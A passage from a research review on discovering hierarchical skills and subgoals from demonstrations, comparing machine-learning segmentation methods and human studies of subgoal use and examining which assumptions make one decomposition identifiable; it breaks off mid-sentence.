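*Learning Options via Compression* compares LOVE with VTA and with DDO, the method from *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, which also maximises likelihood. It also tests other ways of discouraging degenerate decompositions.

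| What training favoured | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only (DDO) | 0.19 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood only (VTA) | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood, with skills of at least three steps (DDO) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Likelihood, with skills of at least three steps (VTA) | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood and less varied use of skills | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Likelihood and fewer boundaries | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
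| Likelihood and a short description (LOVE) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The first two rows have near-perfect recall but very low precision because DDO and VTA learned the degenerate decomposition, with one skill per action. Suppose a demonstration has 16 actions and a correct boundary after each of its three pick-ups. A program that puts a boundary after every action finds all three, so its recall is 1. But only 3 of its 16 boundaries are correct, so its precision is 0.19.

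Requiring skills to last at least three steps ruled out this solution but barely improved the F1 score. Recall was 0.53 and precision was 0.26, which implies about twice as many boundaries as pick-ups, so the programs were still using skills about as short as the rule allowed. DDO and VTA had nearly equal scores, but DDO's skills moved towards objects and stopped at seemingly random places, while VTA's had no apparent structure.

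LOVE's F1 also depended on how many skills it could use. It was 0.35 with two skills, 0.86 with five, and between 0.92 and 0.96 with ten to fifty.

These results show that the added preferences largely determined which decomposition the methods learned from the same 2,000 demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that different decompositions fit the demonstrations equally well, because Jiang and colleagues report that all the main methods reconstructed the demonstrations and reached a high likelihood but give no likelihood values for the grid. They also kept only the best of three random starts for each method, so the scores do not show how much the results varied between starts.

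Performance on new tasks would not have revealed the right decomposition either. When the new task also had three objects, agents using DDO's skills of at least three steps learned about as quickly as agents using LOVE's, even though DDO had put most of the boundaries in the wrong places.

### The right boundaries with the wrong subgoals

The grid comes from *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018). The paper's method, also called CompILE, divides a recording into segments and encodes each one as a code it can use to reproduce the actions. In the pick-up task, CompILE reliably found the boundaries between segments and reproduced the actions almost perfectly.

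However, a method can find every boundary and still misidentify the subgoals. CompILE's codes mostly represented where the agent went, but the program that produced the demonstrations worked from a list of object types. The program's subgoal might have been "pick up a tree" where CompILE's code meant something like "go to the upper right". Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in LOVE's skills.

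In another version of the task, the agent only had to visit objects. It sometimes walked over one on its way to another, and Kipf and colleagues note that this makes the true boundaries ambiguous, as in the corridor example.

In another test, CompILE segmented demonstrations in which a simulated robot arm touched three coloured targets in order. Over five runs, CompILE recovered an average of 62 per cent of the boundaries exactly. When training included the correct label for each segment, this rose to 99.5 per cent. With five targets, the figures were 42 per cent without labels and 98 per cent with them.

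The model could therefore represent the right decomposition, so limited capacity does not explain the errors. Without labels, either another decomposition fitted about as well as the right one, or training failed to find the best one. Kipf and colleagues did not report how well the model reproduced the arm's movements, so we cannot tell which happened.

### Hundreds of trees for one task

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSD, a method that builds nested decompositions in two stages. It first divides recordings into skills by grouping frames that look alike and are close in time. It then writes each recording as a string of skill names and builds a grammar from the strings. When a pair of neighbouring symbols occurs more than once, the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, and it removes any rule that it uses only once.

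They tested HiSD in the video game Minecraft and in Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game inspired by it. For each Craftax task, a planning program provided 500 demonstrations, each in a randomly generated world. For Minecraft, a trained game-playing program provided 500 recordings of collecting two blocks of stone. They counted the different trees HiSD produced and compared them with trees from an earlier method, the Ordered Memory Policy Network (OMPN), and with a set of reference trees.

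| Task (500 demonstrations each) | Reference | HiSD | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, fixed order | 1 | 36 | 500 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, varying order | 7 | 47 | 500 |
| Craftax: wood and stone, any order | 9 | 9 | 499 |
| Craftax: several different goals | 5 | 13 | 391 |
| Minecraft: 14 types of skill | 151 | 500 | 500 |
| Minecraft: 44 types of skill | 293 | 500 | 500 |

Each method produced one tree for each of 500 different recordings, so the table shows how inconsistently each method described recordings of the same task. The 36 or 500 trees in the first row, where only one tree is correct, are not alternative explanations of the same recording.

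Noise could cause much of this inconsistency. HiSD ignores how long each skill lasts, so a slightly late boundary does not change the tree, but one extra or missing segment can. In Minecraft with 44 types of skill, its trees had 283 nodes on average, compared with 23 for the reference trees. Harvey and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first stage, which the grammar algorithm cannot correct.

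OMPN's count is especially hard to interpret because its trees end in sequences of basic actions, such as individual steps of a walk. The route to the nearest tree or stone differs from world to world, so OMPN's trees could all differ even if it grouped the larger subtasks in the same way every time.

### Where the reference trees come from

Harvey and colleagues made the reference trees by writing a program that labels skills from changes in the game, such as a new item in the player's inventory, and then running their own grammar algorithm on the labels. The trees therefore do not record the demonstrators' plans, and the reference count is what HiSD's second stage would produce if its first stage made no errors. Harvey and colleagues say that their "ground truth" labels are annotations based on knowledge of the game, not universal truths.

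The fixed-order pickaxe task shows how much the recovered hierarchy depends on the algorithm. The task's single reference tree lists seven steps with no smaller groups. Seven steps in a fixed order can be grouped into 903 different trees, all of which could produce the same sequence. The algorithm returns the flat tree because no smaller group ever occurs without the rest. Harvey and colleagues describe HiSD's nested tree for this task as informative, although it disagrees with the reference.

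In the wood and stone task, the demonstrator collects each material twice, which allows only six orders, but there are nine reference trees. If each recording contains only those four collections, the grammar algorithm must have given different trees to some recordings with the same order. In that case, HiSD's count of nine matches an inconsistent reference.

Learned decompositions can also be compared with human annotations. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* applied DDO to expert-annotated recordings of surgeons operating a robot. For 72 per cent of DDO's boundaries, exactly one expert annotation fell within a 300-millisecond window around the boundary, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing. This shows that DDO and the experts marked many of the same changes in the surgeons' activity, but the annotations do not record when the surgeons adopted new subgoals.

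### What researchers tell the programs in advance

The information that each method needs besides the demonstrations is a rough measure of what its developers did not expect the demonstrations to supply.

| Method | Information supplied in advance |
|---|---|
| DDO | number of levels and number of options at each level |
| CompILE | number of segments, their typical length and number of skills |
| VTA | maximum number of segments and maximum length |
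| OMPN | depth of the tree, number of skills and order of the subtasks |
| LOVE | maximum number of skills and minimum length |
| HiSD | maximum number of skills |

The entry for VTA describes the original VTA, and the entry for LOVE describes its grid experiments. Harvey and colleagues also gave CompILE the order of the subtasks to test it under favourable conditions.

HiSD appears to need the least help, but the table leaves some of it out. One of its settings controls the minimum expected segment length, and Harvey and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each task. To compare trees, they also used the run of each method whose segments best matched the reference labels, which a user without such labels could not have chosen.

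Sometimes a program can choose one of these numbers from data. *DDCO* (2017), an extension of DDO, selects the number of options that gives the highest likelihood to demonstrations held back from training. This comparison can reveal that a model has too few options or has overfitted the training data, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same observable behavior.

Other methods make decompositions agree by design. In *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the program receives 71 recordings, each labeled with one of three kitchen tasks. It finds the most typical sequence of skills for each task and makes every recording of that task follow it. This can add a boundary to a recording where the program had not found one. The consistency is useful for controlling a robot, but it is not evidence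 that the demonstrators all used that sequence.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how well different models predicted the next step in new recordings. A flat model that knew only the task had an average error of 2.09, while the errors of the hierarchical models ranged from about 7 to 13. A hierarchy may still be easier to reuse or inspect, but it did not improve prediction in this experiment.

### Instability and non-identifiability

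Conflicting decompositions can result from instability or from non-identifiability. A method is *unstable* if small changes, such as a new random start or a slightly different recording, lead it to a different answer. Non-identifiability depends only on the kind of data and on which explanations we allow, not on the method.

Either problem can occur without the other. Zhang and Paschalidis' algorithm sometimes settled on a poor solution, which can happen even when the data could identify a better one. A program that always returned the flat tree for a seven-step sequence would be stable, although 902 other trees would fit equally well. DDO and VTA came close to this in the grid, where both settled on single-action skills. Agreement between runs or methods is therefore not evidence that they have found the demonstrator's subgoals.

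Comparing fit helps to distinguish a failed search from a tie between decompositions. If two runs recover different decompositions and one gives new demonstrations a clearly higher probability, the other run probably failed to find the best solution. If both fit equally well, and still do as the number of demonstrations grows, a tie becomes more plausible. Proving an exact tie requires a derivation, because a finite experiment cannot rule out a very small difference.

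By this standard, the coloured-frame experiments are the best evidence here of a tie in practice, because they report fit and boundaries together. Harvey and colleagues report tree counts without a measure of fit, so the counts are evidence only of instability. Their test of how many skills to allow also suggests instability. For the fixed-order pickaxe task, the average overlap between HiSD's segments and the reference was 78 per cent with five skills, 47 per cent with six and 76 per cent with seven. Each figure comes from one run, and six skills are unlikely to be so much worse than both five and seven.

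### An experiment on depth

None of these experiments directly tests whether deeper hierarchies allow more explanations that fit the demonstrations equally well. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* compared hierarchies with one and two levels of options in a grid with four rooms. Agents learned faster with two levels, but the comparison measured reward, not whether repeated runs found the same options. Chen and colleagues trained each of their methods three times and likewise compared the rewards.

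A direct test would vary the depth, hold the fit fixed and measure how much the solutions differ. It could work as follows:

1. Write a demonstrator with known options, in an environment small enough to calculate likelihoods exactly, and record one set of demonstrations.
2. Train models with one, two and three levels on those demonstrations, using many random starts for each depth.
3. Keep only the runs whose likelihood on new demonstrations is within a small, fixed distance of the best run at any depth.
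4. Match up the names of the skills, remove levels that make no choices, and measure how often the remaining runs disagree about boundaries and groupings.

Removing idle levels prevents deeper models from differing in ways unrelated to the demonstrator. The comparison should also treat each level separately, since a deeper tree has more boundaries and groups that could differ.

If more explanations fit the demonstrations equally well as depth increases, disagreement should grow with depth and persist even with a stricter limit on fit and more demonstrations. Disagreement caused by poor training should shrink as the limit becomes stricter. Repeating the experiment with a demonstrator whose options are provably identifiable would show how much disagreement training causes on its own.

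Random starts might still miss many of the explanations that fit equally well, because training may tend to produce one type of solution. A stronger test would train a second model to fit the demonstrations as well as the first while dividing them as differently as possible. Jiang and colleagues' training procedure could be adapted for this. It shortens the description of the skills while keeping the error in reproducing the actions below a set limit. A researcher could keep that limit but reward disagreement with an earlier run instead of shorter descriptions.

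## What happens when people's subgoals can be checked?

Researchers can't read a person's subgoals the way they can read a program's options from its code, so some have looked for evidence beyond the path, such as a list of required errands, an answer to a question, a written plan or a brain response. This evidence can distinguish between explanations that fit the path equally well. But people can make up a subgoal when asked for one, so their answer may not reveal the plan they used.

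### Guessing what a worker had to collect

Nakahashi and colleagues gave observers a puzzle with known answers. A warehouse had three delivery points and nine items in three rows of three. Each job had one or two "item lists", and the worker followed one of them on each delivery. A list had one to three items, with at most one from each row, so there were 4³ − 1 = 63 possible lists. Workers could also pick up extra items that did not lengthen their path, so passing an item did not prove it was on the list.

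The 29 observers first practised a job themselves. They then saw 22 jobs, with eight paths for each, and had to work out how many lists each job had and which items were on them.

The researchers modelled these judgments with a likelihood and a prior. A path has likelihood 0 if it misses an item on the list. Otherwise, its likelihood is a product over all its steps:

P(path | list) = product of P(next position | current position, current subgoal)

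The current subgoal is the next item on the list or, after the last item, the delivery point. The softmax rule gives the probability of each step, with β = 6 and a penalty of 2 per step. A step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, so it is about 26 billion (exp(6 × 4)) times less likely than a step in the right direction. Under this model, almost any detour therefore implies that the worker had to collect something.

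The prior makes all lists equally probable and uses a Chinese restaurant process to decide which paths share a list. The setting that controls how readily new lists are added is 0.015, which gives a prior probability of about 96 per cent that all eight paths come from one list. The model therefore infers a second list only if the paths are strong evidence for one.

For each possible list, the researchers compared the share of observers who chose it with the probability the model assigned to it. They did the same for three simpler models.

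| Model | How it infers lists | Correlation with observers |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | looks for lists that several paths share | 0.973 |
| Independent | uses the same likelihood but treats each path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | assumes that every item on a path was on the list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | scores a list by the share of paths that contain it | 0.267 |

The full model differs from the independent one only in allowing paths to share lists. Its higher correlation suggests that observers looked for a few lists that could explain all eight paths together.

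### When every item is on a shortest path

In one job, every path detoured to item 5 and also passed other items. Observers concluded that item 5 was the only item on the list, and the full model gave the same result.

Other jobs had no detours to help observers infer the lists. In one, every path was an efficient route to the delivery point, so a worker with nothing to collect could have taken it. The observers still correctly inferred the job's two lists, one with only item 1 and one with only item 3. This fits the same reasoning about coincidence as in the 3 by 3 grid.

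The rules helped the observers a lot. The observers knew that every job had a list and that only items could be on it, so they never had to consider a worker who had no subgoals or who was avoiding part of the warehouse.

The researchers also set the lists themselves, so no worker had a private plan that might differ from the list. The study shows that people and the model reach similar conclusions under the same assumptions, but it does not test whether those assumptions hold for real workers. Even a correct list does not specify the whole plan, because a worker with three items to collect might treat two of them as a single errand.

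### A simulated helper

In a second experiment, a simulation with no human participants, Nakahashi and colleagues tested whether the inferred lists were useful. A helper program learned from earlier deliveries, observed the start of a new one and predicted which item from the third row the worker needed. Once its confidence was high enough, the helper went to fetch the item, and the worker planned a new route that left out that item. Each delivery scored 100 points, minus 2 for every action the worker took.

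After seeing only a few deliveries, a helper that used the full model scored almost as well as one that knew the true lists. Helpers that used the simpler models generally scored lower, and their results varied more.

The simulated worker planned almost exactly as the helper assumed, but a real person might not. The helper's task was also easier than recovering a whole plan, because the helper had to identify only which item to fetch, not when the worker had decided to collect it or how the worker had grouped the errands.

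### Asking people for their subgoals

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) asked people about their own subgoals. They used 30 maps, each with eight places joined by links. Each participant learned one map by making 60 journeys, half of which needed only one move. The screen arranged the places at random in a circle and usually showed only the links from the current place, so people could not trace a route by eye. Of the 952 participants who finished, the analysis covers the 806 whose routes were efficient enough.

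After the journeys, participants answered three kinds of question:

- For ten journeys, they planned a route and chose a place to visit along the way.
- For the same ten journeys, they chose the place they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would not set one.
- They chose one place on the map for instant teleportation.

The first question could easily produce made-up subgoals, because participants had to choose a place between the start and the goal even if they would normally plan the whole route at once. The second question let them say they had no subgoal. But the tutorial had already explained subgoals using a road trip as an example, and a message during the journeys suggested that setting subgoals might help.

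### Do the answers match the routes?

Some questions were about journeys the participant had already made. Correa and colleagues selected the cases where the participant had taken a shortest route and at least one other route was equally short. They checked whether the route taken went through the place the participant later named.

| Question | Route went through the named place | Expected by chance | Difference |
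|---|---|---|---|
| Which place would you set as a subgoal? | 75.3% | 70.5% | 4.8 points |
| Which place would you visit along the way? | 70.7% | 65.2% | 5.5 points |

The match rate was 75 per cent, but someone who chose at random among the shortest routes would have passed through the named places about 70 per cent of the time, because those places tended to be on many of the routes. Only the difference of about 5 points is evidence of a link between the subgoals people reported and the routes they took. That difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both questions).

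A simple model helps to interpret this difference. Suppose that on a share *q* of journeys, people chose a route because it went through the place they later named, and that otherwise they chose at random among the shortest routes. For the subgoal question,

q + (1 − q) × 0.705 = 0.753

which gives *q* ≈ 0.16. The other question also gives about 0.16. Under this model, the named place determined the route on only about one journey in six.

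The true share could be higher. Some named places may not have been on any shortest route, and participants may have changed their plans in the minutes between the journey and the question. Correa and colleagues separated the two so that the questions would not influence the routes, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened the link.

The true share could also be lower, because a match does not prove that the subgoal came first. People may have named a place because they remembered passing through it, or they may have preferred a familiar place both when travelling and when answering.

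### How reliable are subgoal reports?

For each map, the two questions about journeys produced nearly the same pattern of popular places, with a correlation of 0.98. Participants also tended to agree with others who had learned the same map. The average correlation between one person's choices and the group's was 0.71 for the subgoal question and 0.63 for the question about a place along the way. It was only 0.37 for the teleportation question, which may involve a different kind of decision, since a good place to teleport to isn't necessarily a good place to stop.

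However, people can give consistent answers without having used the subgoals they report. Suppose everyone asked to name a place along the way picks one on many routes. Their answers will agree with one another and change little with the wording of the question, even if nobody thought about that place while travelling.

The best predictor of the answers was *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. People may have used central places to plan their journeys, or they may have looked for a central place only when they had to answer.

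Correa and colleagues found evidence that people weren't just naming the places they had visited most. They chose the single-move journeys to even out the number of visits to each place, and betweenness still predicted the answers better than visit counts did. Betweenness was also the best predictor of which route people took when several were equally short. This suggests that central places influenced the journeys as well as the answers, although people may prefer routes through such places without treating them as subgoals.

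Participants who more often said they would not set a subgoal tended to take longer routes, with a correlation of 0.29. Subgoals may have helped the others plan. But inattentive participants might have both navigated poorly and clicked on the goal to finish quickly.

Quine objected that asking speakers which grammar they follow is circular unless their answers can be tested independently. Comparing the subgoals people report with the routes they took earlier provides such a test. This evidence suggests that reports contain some information about how a group navigates, but a single report is weak evidence about the plan behind a particular journey.

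### Why theories agree about bottlenecks

Correa and colleagues also used the answers to compare theories of how people choose subgoals. They propose that people choose subgoals that make good routes easier to find. Solway and colleagues propose that people divide the map so that the best routes can be described briefly. Tomov and colleagues propose that people group places so that there are many links within each group and few between groups.

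Suppose a map has two tight clusters of places joined by a single link. The two ends of that link are on every route between the clusters, lie at the edges of the clusters, and are convenient places to split the search for a route. All three theories therefore predict that people will choose them as subgoals. If people do, the result supports all three and gives no reason to prefer one.

Such bottlenecks also make people's reports harder to check. If someone reports aiming for the bottleneck, their route will match the report whether or not it is true, as with the doorway between two rooms.

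The theories disagree more on other maps. If the clusters meet at a single place instead of a link, a theory based on groups has to assign that place to one side or the other, so it is unclear whether the subgoal should be the last place in one group or the first place in the next. On a map with no clear clusters, Tomov and colleagues' theory spreads its predictions over many places, while betweenness and one version of the search-cost theory favour places that are close to most others.

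Correa and colleagues calculated the theories' predictions for all 11,117 connected maps of eight places. They chose the experiment's 30 maps at random from the 1,676 with enough long journeys, to avoid testing only maps with obvious bottlenecks. A version of their search-cost theory predicted the answers better than the two theories based on groups, and betweenness did better still. They suggest that people may use betweenness as a shortcut for reducing the effort of planning. But they doubt that participants calculated it exactly, because that requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places.

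### Plans written as programs

In a later study, *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (2025), Correa, Sanborn and colleagues had people write their hierarchies down. They used Lightbot, a game in which players write a program that guides a robot around a grid to turn on all the lights. A program can use five actions (walk, jump, turn left, turn right and activate light) and up to four subroutines that the player defines, which can include other subroutines.

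The analysis covers 1,668 programs that 171 people with little or no programming experience wrote for ten tasks. Shorter programs earned larger bonuses, up to 40 cents per task for the shortest.

This design lets researchers see different hierarchies behind the same behaviour. For one task, Correa and colleagues compare three programs that produced the most common sequence, which had 22 actions.

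| Program | Instructions | People |
|---|---|---|
| One subroutine, used three times | 15 | 50 |
| The same subroutine, plus another that turns left and then calls it | 15 | 3 |
| One subroutine that includes the left turn, used twice | 18 | 3 |

The lengths imply that the first subroutine has five instructions. Three calls to it replace 15 of the 22 actions, and its definition adds five instructions, so the total is 22 − 15 + 3 + 5 = 15. In the second program, the extra subroutine shortens the main program by two instructions but takes two to define, so the total stays the same.

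Someone watching the robot could not tell these programs apart, although the second has an extra level of nesting and the third starts its subroutine one action earlier. Participants wrote between 32 and 125 different programs per task, but those totals include programs that produced different actions, so they do not show how many hierarchies participants used for any one action sequence.

### A preference for reuse

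Length alone cannot explain the first program's popularity, because the second is just as short. In another task, 19 people wrote a 16-instruction program and only three wrote a 15-instruction one, even though both produced the same 20 actions and the shorter program earned a larger bonus. The more popular program had a shorter subroutine and used it more often.

Correa and colleagues explain this with a model that applies the Chinese restaurant process to the parts of a plan, so the more a subroutine has been used, the more likely it is to be used again. The larger the model's parameter α, the more readily it creates new subroutines.

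The Bayesian information criterion rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better. On this criterion, the reuse model scored 26,987, compared with 33,582 for a model that favours short programs and 31,769 for one that favours few actions. Combining reuse with a preference for few actions gave the best score, 25,680.

### What the programs leave open

The program causes every action the robot takes, so the hierarchy behind the robot's behaviour is known exactly. The hierarchy that the program's writer planned with is less clear. Someone might plan with subroutines from the start, or might work out the whole route first and then look for repeated sections to shorten. Correa and colleagues acknowledge that the two can't be told apart from the finished program. They note that a preference for few actions predicted people's programs better than a preference for short programs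 did, which could mean that people found a short route first and compressed it afterwards.

The game may also have encouraged people to use more hierarchy than they normally would, because it provided spaces for subroutines and its instructions gave examples of how to use them. Subroutines, like options, also don't necessarily have an aim.

The researchers also changed 52 per cent of the programs before their main analysis, so that more would match programs their model could generate. In 28 per cent of programs, they replaced any subroutine that was called only once with the actions inside it. Using a subroutine only once makes a program longer, which reduces the bonus. Some people may have written such subroutines because they thought of the actions as a unit, in which case replacing them removed part of the hierarchy those people had in mind.

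Correa and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original programs, and the reuse model still predicted them best. But the best value of α rose from about 4 to 68, which implies that people were much more willing to create new subroutines than the main analysis suggested.

### A package that jumps

In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) looked for signs of a subgoal while people were still pursuing it. Participants used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then to a house. On some deliveries, the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

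The experiment relied on *prediction errors*, which are responses to prospects becoming better or worse than expected. Suppose that reaching a target *n* steps away is worth 0.9ⁿ. The package starts 4 steps from the truck and 6 from the house, then jumps to a spot 7 steps from the truck and 3 from the house. The delivery still takes 10 steps, so its value stays at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. But the value of reaching the package falls from 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A person therefore has reason to be disappointed by the jump if reaching the package is one of their subgoals, but not if they care only about completing the delivery.

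The spots that keep the total distance the same form an ellipse around the truck and the house. For comparison, the researchers used jumps to another spot on the ellipse that was as far from the truck as before.

They carried out three experiments:

- Nine people wore electrodes on their scalps. Jumps away from the truck produced a more negative electrical response than the comparison jumps, measured between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the jump.
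- Thirty people did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that earlier studies had linked to disappointing outcomes, rose with the predicted size of the error.
- Fourteen people did a version in which the package jumped closer to the truck. Activity in the right nucleus accumbens, a region linked to unexpectedly good outcomes, rose with the predicted size of the error. The left one showed no significant effect.

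The review *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* cites this study and one by Diuk and colleagues as support for prediction errors about both goals and subgoals.

### Was the package a reward?

People might have found picking up the package rewarding in itself, and a one-time reward like this can explain a detour as well as a subgoal can. To test this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues had 22 people choose between two packages. If picking one up were rewarding, and people valued earlier rewards more, they should have preferred packages closer to the truck. Total distance strongly affected their choices, but distance to the package had no detectable effect.

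This test works only if people discount later rewards. Without discounting, they would have no reason to prefer an earlier pick-up, even if they enjoyed the pick-up. But then a jump that left the total distance unchanged would not alter the value of the delivery, so the reward could not explain the brain responses. The reward explanation therefore requires discounting strong enough to affect the brain responses but too weak to show up in people's choices.

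The researchers also considered whether the jumps had simply attracted attention. They argue against this explanation because shifts of attention usually produce a positive electrical response, whereas they found a negative one. Brain regions that control such shifts did not respond to the change in distance to the package either. The response in the anterior cingulate cortex remained after the researchers accounted for how far the package had moved.

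The participants did not have to report a subgoal, and the electrical response began within a fraction of a second, so they are unlikely to have made up the subgoal to answer a question. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people were using a subgoal as they acted than the reports or the programs are. The evidence is still indirect, because the same brain regions respond to other events, and someone could track the distance to the package without having a separate plan for reaching it.

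The rules also required everyone to collect the package, so the researchers knew where to look for a subgoal. They assumed that people would treat the delivery as a hierarchy, and acknowledge that a flat policy could produce the same behaviour. Their results are averages over many jumps and many people. To find an unknown subgoal in one person's delivery, a researcher would need a much clearer signal and a way to test places other than the required pickup.

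## Which assumptions single out one explanation, and what do they prove?

Most recordings come without an errand list, a written plan or a brain scan that might indicate the subgoals. A method that returns a single hierarchy therefore has to use assumptions to choose among explanations that fit the recording equally well. Different assumptions can favour different explanations, and the recording can contradict only some of those assumptions.

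### One recording, two possible boundaries

The detour into a dead end is a good test case. The only corridor from S to G passes through D, X is a side room off D, and the recorded route is S-D-X-D-G. Suppose that each skill has a fixed move for each cell and stops either on reaching a particular cell or after a set number of moves. The high-level policy takes the route so far as input.

A single skill cannot leave D for X the first time and for G the second, so there must be a boundary at X, on the return to D, or at both. A boundary on the first visit to D is optional, so six divisions fit the recording with probability 1. Two of them have only two parts:

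- In the *errand* explanation, the demonstrator goes to X and then to G, with the boundary at X.
- In the *round-trip* explanation, the demonstrator looks into X and comes back to D, then goes to G, with the boundary on the return to D.

| Further assumption | Explanation it selects |
|---|---|
| Each part has at least two moves | errand |
| Each part has at least three moves | neither |
| Each part is a shortest path to its end | errand |
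| The list of skills used is as short as possible | tie |
| The skills also explain a second recording, X-D-G | errand |
| The skills also explain a second recording, S-D-X-D | round trip |
| Each change of skill begins with a surprising action | round trip |

### Few skills and minimum lengths

Preferring the fewest *parts* reduces the six divisions to two and excludes the degenerate decomposition with one part per move. But preferring the fewest *skills* excludes nothing, because two skills are enough for all six. For example, the skill that leads to X can stop at D and start again, which adds a boundary but no new skill.

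Recordings can show that a proposed number of skills is too small, and here they show that one skill is not enough. They cannot show that the number is too large, because the extra skills can be clones of the others. A mere preference for few skills cannot be refuted because it makes no prediction.

Some methods impose a single number of subtasks on all the demonstrations. *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses shifts in a demonstrator's gaze to find the boundaries between subtasks. It takes the most common count across the demonstrations as the true number of subtasks, then adjusts its detection thresholds by 1 per cent at a time to make the other demonstrations match. Because the thresholds are adjusted to produce this agreement, the agreement is not evidence that the number is right.

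A minimum length of two moves selects the errand explanation, but a minimum of three rules out all six divisions, because two parts would need at least six moves and the recording has four. A recording can therefore refute a minimum length, but only if we restrict what a skill can do, since a skill with memory could produce all four moves as one part.

Length limits can also move boundaries. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, divide recordings of Minecraft into skills. One of the programs they train needs segments of 15 to 200 frames, so they turn segments of 12, 12, 6, 196 and 37 frames into segments of 24, 200 and 39.

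### Efficient pursuit and shared skills

If the demonstrator pursues each subgoal efficiently, the round-trip explanation fails, because S-D-X-D is not a shortest path to D. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* relies on this kind of assumption when it compares each demonstrated action with the best action for reaching a candidate subgoal. The assumption excludes subgoals that the demonstrator moved away from, but all eight sets of subgoals in the five-cell corridor remain possible.

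If the list of subgoals is fixed and the demonstrator makes no mistakes, a single wasted step would refute the assumption that the demonstrator pursues subgoals efficiently. If the number of subgoals is unlimited, no path can refute that assumption, because every cell on the path could be a subgoal, and every move is a shortest path to the next cell.

Assuming a shared library of skills can favour either explanation, depending on which other recordings the library must account for. A second recording that starts in the side room, X-D-G, favours the errand explanation because it matches that explanation's second skill exactly, while the round-trip explanation needs a new skill for getting from X to D. A second recording of someone who looks into the room and stops at D favours the round trip, because now the errand explanation needs a new skill. A single recording that the library cannot produce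 refutes it if we know the whole library, but not if we can add skills freely.

### Short descriptions

Jiang and colleagues measure the length of a description by the average number of bits needed to list the skills in a recording. This equals the number of parts multiplied by the entropy of the skills, which is the average number of bits needed to name one skill. Each explanation of the detour uses two skills, once each, so both explanations need 2 bits.

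The coloured-frame videos show a more serious tie. Each video has six patterns with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so naming one pattern takes about 1.52 bits on average.

| What each skill covers | Number of skills | Parts per video | Bits per part | Bits per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3 | 18 | 1.52 | 27.4 |
| One pattern | 3 | 6 | 1.52 | 9.1 |
| Two patterns | 9 | 3 | 3.04 | 9.1 |
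| Whole video | 729 | 1 | 9.13 | 9.1 |

This measure rules out one skill per frame but not one skill per video. A complete description would also specify the skills, which would favour three skills over nine or 729. Jiang and colleagues do not directly minimise the part that specifies the skills. They rely instead on the tendency of neural network training to find simple solutions. When a pattern's colour depends on the previous one, as in their second set of videos, naming patterns in pairs makes the list shorter, so the measure favours the longer skills.

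A recording can't refute the rule of choosing the skills that give the shortest description, because the rule isn't a claim about the demonstrator. The claim that people *plan* with the shortest description is testable, and the Lightbot players who preferred a 16-instruction program to a 15-instruction one are evidence against it.

### A surprising action at each switch

Deng and colleagues train a program to predict a player's next action from the preceding frames. They mark a boundary wherever the recorded action is much less probable than the program's predictions usually make it. They justify this with three assumptions:

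- **Consistency:** given everything observed so far, the probability that the skill is about to change is always below 1/*K*, for some large *K*.
- **Confidence:** the current skill gives the chosen action a probability above *c*, with exceptions of probability at most δ.
- **Surprise:** the old skill gives the first action after a change less than *m*/2 times the probability it typically gave earlier actions.

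Their theorem concerns the predicted probability of the next action, divided by the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities since the last boundary. If the skill stays the same, then with probability above 1 − δ,

ratio > c(K − 1)/K

If the skill changes after *t* steps, then with probability above 1 − *t*δ,

ratio < Km / (2(K − 1)) + 1 / (c(K − 1))

With *K* = 100, *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.2, the ratio is above 0.495 without a change and below about 0.12 with one, so a threshold between these values separates the two cases. The guarantee weakens the longer a skill runs. If δ is 0.001, it covers at least 90 per cent of changes after 100 steps but guarantees nothing after 1,000.

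The theorem's consistency assumption is stronger than it sounds, because it excludes many ordinary subgoals, which end at a visible and predictable moment. A door-opening skill that ends whenever the door is open violates the assumption, because a change is certain once the observer sees the open door. Similarly, an observer who knows that the tea maker always takes a cup after switching on the kettle will expect the next action.

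Deng and colleagues acknowledge that changes without a surprising action are hard to detect. Crafting an item in Minecraft involves no abrupt movement, for example, so they add boundaries from the game's log of events. They also set the detection threshold by hand, at 18 above the average loss. If the loss uses natural logarithms, an action counts as a boundary under this threshold only when it is about 66 million times less probable than is typical for its segment.

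Two game-playing programs retrained on these segments did on average 63.7 and 52.1 per cent better on short tasks than the original versions, which used segments of fixed or random length. This shows that the segments are useful, but nobody compared them with the players' own changes of plan. The method often split fights into many short segments, perhaps because players' actions are harder to predict during fights.

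Consistently poor predictions from a good model would count against the confidence assumption. We can't check the surprise assumption without knowing when the skill changed. The errand explanation violates the surprise assumption, because X has only one exit and leaving through it is unsurprising, but the explanation still fits the recording perfectly.

### Subgoals as selection variables

Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, try to establish with statistical tests what kind of hidden variable a subgoal is. They consider three ways in which a hidden variable could link the demonstrator's state and action:

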